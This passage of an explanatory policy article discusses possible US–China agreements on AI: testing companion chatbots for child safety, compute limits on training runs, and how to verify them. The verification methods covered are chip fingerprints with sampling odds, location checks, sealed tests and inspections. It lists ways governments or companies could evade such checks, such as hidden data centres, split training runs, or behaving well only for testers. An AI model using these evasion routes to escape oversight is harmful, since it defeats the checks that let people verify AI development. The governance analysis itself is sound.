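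Testers could check the second promise by opening an account and writing as a 13-year-old would. They need no access to the model's files, so the check exposes no secrets. The first promise is harder to test, because in many countries a tester who produced such an image would commit a crime. In November 2025, Britain proposed changing its law to let authorised testers do this work. A company could cheat by making its product behave well only in the languages that foreign testers use. A government could also enforce the rule against large companies but ignore altered copies of free models, which offenders may prefer.

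American and Chinese authorities are already moving toward similar rules on companion chatbots. California passed a law in October 2025 that includes rules on suicide and on young users, and China's internet regulator proposed rules on the same problems that December. An agreement would therefore have to add something to these domestic rules, such as joint testing or quick removal of material that the other country reports.

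The UN already has a treaty that could support this work. The Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in December 2024, requires its parties to criminalize online child sexual abuse material. China and Russia signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, but the United States did not sign then. Human rights groups dislike the treaty because it also requires governments to help each other collect electronic evidence for many other crimes. A separate technical agreement, perhaps through the ITU, would avoid that dispute.

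### Very large training runs

The most demanding of the four subjects is a limit on how much computing power anyone may use to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China restrict dangerous research and the scale of training, while preserving access to existing uses of AI. The researchers, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction if companies build it too early.

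Large training runs leave physical evidence. At the rate given above, 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 H100 chips running for 100 days. Newer chips are faster, but a run of this size still needs a large building with its own power supply and cooling. Other countries could look for such buildings by satellite and count the chips their own companies sell.

A government might cheat by hiding a data centre, splitting one training run among several sites, or claiming that chips used to train a new model were being used to answer customers' questions. Better training methods would also weaken the limit, even if nobody cheated. If they cut the computing needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, after three years a developer would need only a 27th as much, or about 1,100 of the same chips. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to watch many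 more buildings, including some owned by universities and ordinary businesses.

The shared interest is also much weaker than in the other three cases. The American government wants to protect its lead in computing power, and Chinese officials could fear that a limit would make that lead permanent. In the comparison of documents, restrictions on data and computing power were among the topics with the least overlap. A secret breach might also bring a large and lasting gain, which makes restraint hard to sustain even if breaches are detected quickly.

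If the two powers ever wanted such a limit, they would have to negotiate its core between themselves, because their companies train most of the models it would cover. A wider body could later keep the records and employ inspectors. The General Assembly could endorse the result but has little to offer before then.

### Ways of checking

Researchers have proposed several ways to verify agreements on AI, and some already exist in other settings.

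| Method | What it could show | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| **Declarations** | What a government or company admits to | In use inside countries and the EU, but not between rivals |
| **Satellite images and power records** | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | In use by researchers |
| **Location checks on chips** | Which country a chip is in | Early software exists |
| **Inspections of data centres** | How many chips are there and how operators have connected them | Proposed for agreements between rivals |
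| **Records inside chips** | What the chips have been training | Research |
| **Sealed tests** | Whether a model passes a test, and nothing else | Small trials |

EU law already requires developers to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Such declarations are useful mainly because inspectors can compare them with what they find, and because a false statement is much easier to condemn than silence. A declaration proves little by itself, since it can be false.

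Satellite images can reveal a building and its cooling equipment but not what the chips inside are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a short digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data and settings.
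3. Inspectors collect the fingerprints from a random sample of chips.
4. They repeat short parts of the recorded run and see whether the same fingerprints come out.

A fingerprint that matches no declared run would be evidence of a secret one. The inspectors would not have to visit every chip. If a secret run uses a share f of the chips on a register, and inspectors choose n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of the guilty chips is about

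1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the run uses 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 chips gives a 95% chance of catching it. If it uses 0.1%, inspectors need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. The size of the register hardly matters, so even a country with millions of chips would not need a large inspection team.

A sample drawn from the register leaves out any chips that aren't listed there. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so its sales records would be a good start toward a complete register. But smugglers have moved many American-designed chips into China despite export controls, and foreigners can only estimate how many chips Chinese factories make.

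Software can help locate a chip by timing its messages to and from computers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that the chip is nearby. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind. In July of that year, after American politicians called for tracking features, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain possible "backdoors" in chips for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

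China is unlikely to trust a verification tool that an American company controls, and American officials would likewise distrust one from Huawei. Bucknall and colleagues therefore suggest that rivals develop these tools in the open and pay outsiders who find flaws. Openness would not remove every hidden weakness, especially in chips, but it would make sabotage riskier to attempt.

Sealed tests could protect the model itself. Experts from both countries would first examine a computer in a guarded room. One side would then load its model, and the other would load its questions. The computer would run the test, display "pass" or "fail", and erase everything else, except perhaps a fingerprint of the model's files. Inspectors could use the fingerprint later to check that the company was using the version it had submitted. Small trials suggest that testers can keep their questions private in this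 way. Hiding a frontier model and secret questions from two hostile intelligence services would be much harder.

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment that could confirm that a closed container held weapons plutonium. It measured the radiation inside but showed inspectors only a red or green light, which kept the weapon's design secret. Engineers demonstrated it successfully, but the governments never used it.

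### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that countries seldom limit their weapons because inspections that reveal enough to show a country is keeping its promise can also make that country easier to attack. They found this problem in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War. By their estimate, these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

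Suppose inspectors' access is rated from 0 (none) to 10 (they may copy anything). The inspecting side needs at least level 6 to be confident of catching a cheat. The host side will accept at most level 4, because beyond that it would lose more from what the inspectors learn than it would gain from the AI limit. Both sides want the limit, but no level of access suits both. If a sealed test lets inspectors catch cheats at level 3, the two sides can agree without trusting each other any more.

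Hosts have good reason to worry about what inspectors learn. American intelligence used the UN's inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's officials, as American newspapers reported in 1999. In a data centre, inspectors might learn how engineers connect thousands of chips, which security systems protect the models, and where a missile or a hacker could do the most damage. The leading country risks revealing its methods, and the other may not want its rival to know how far behind it is.

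The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992, eased a similar conflict by limiting what inspectors could see. Its members flew over one another's territory with certified cameras, sharp enough to distinguish a tank from a lorry but no sharper than the treaty allowed. The United States and Russia took part for nearly two decades, until the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. An AI equivalent might let inspectors count chips and measure electricity use without reading any code.

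The conflict is much milder for some subjects. For example, a tester who poses as a child on a public website learns nothing that a customer couldn't. Biological laboratories are near the other extreme, because an inspector may have to study the organisms and the research to tell a weapon from a vaccine.

### Leaks and distractions

Some officials and researchers oppose joint safety work because safer AI is often also more capable AI. In one common training method, people rate a model's answers, and developers then adjust the model to give answers people prefer. Researchers valued this method partly as a way to make models safer, but it also made chatbots much more useful. Similarly, any army would want a technique that made AI agents follow orders reliably.

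Bucknall and colleagues take this risk seriously but cite a case where sharing a safety device was worthwhile. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. A Soviet accident could have started a war, so the United States gained from better Soviet locks.

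AI safety methods are often hard to separate from the systems they protect, so governments have good reason to begin with procedures and checks and keep their training methods to themselves. A complete ban on joint work might not prevent many leaks, though, since researchers already publish a great deal. Since 2017, American researchers have co-written AI safety papers with Chinese scientists more often than with those from any other foreign country.

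Others object that diplomats will choose easy subjects and neglect dangerous ones. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that common ground does not show where talks would be most valuable. If Scher and colleagues are right about the risk of extinction, an agreement on children's chatbots would not address the greatest danger, and two presidents could present it as proof that they had AI under control.

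Easy agreements have a poor record of building trust, though supporters of starting small often cite this benefit. The Soviet Union, for example, supplied smallpox vaccine to the world while it was preparing smallpox as a weapon. An easy subject is more useful if it produces a tool that a harder one will need. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify the treaty for 16 years, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately. In 1988 scientists from each country took their instruments to the other's test site and measured an explosion there. The two governments agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, and the treaty took effect that December. American and Chinese engineers could try something similar with a sealed test, starting with an old model that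 both governments are willing to expose.
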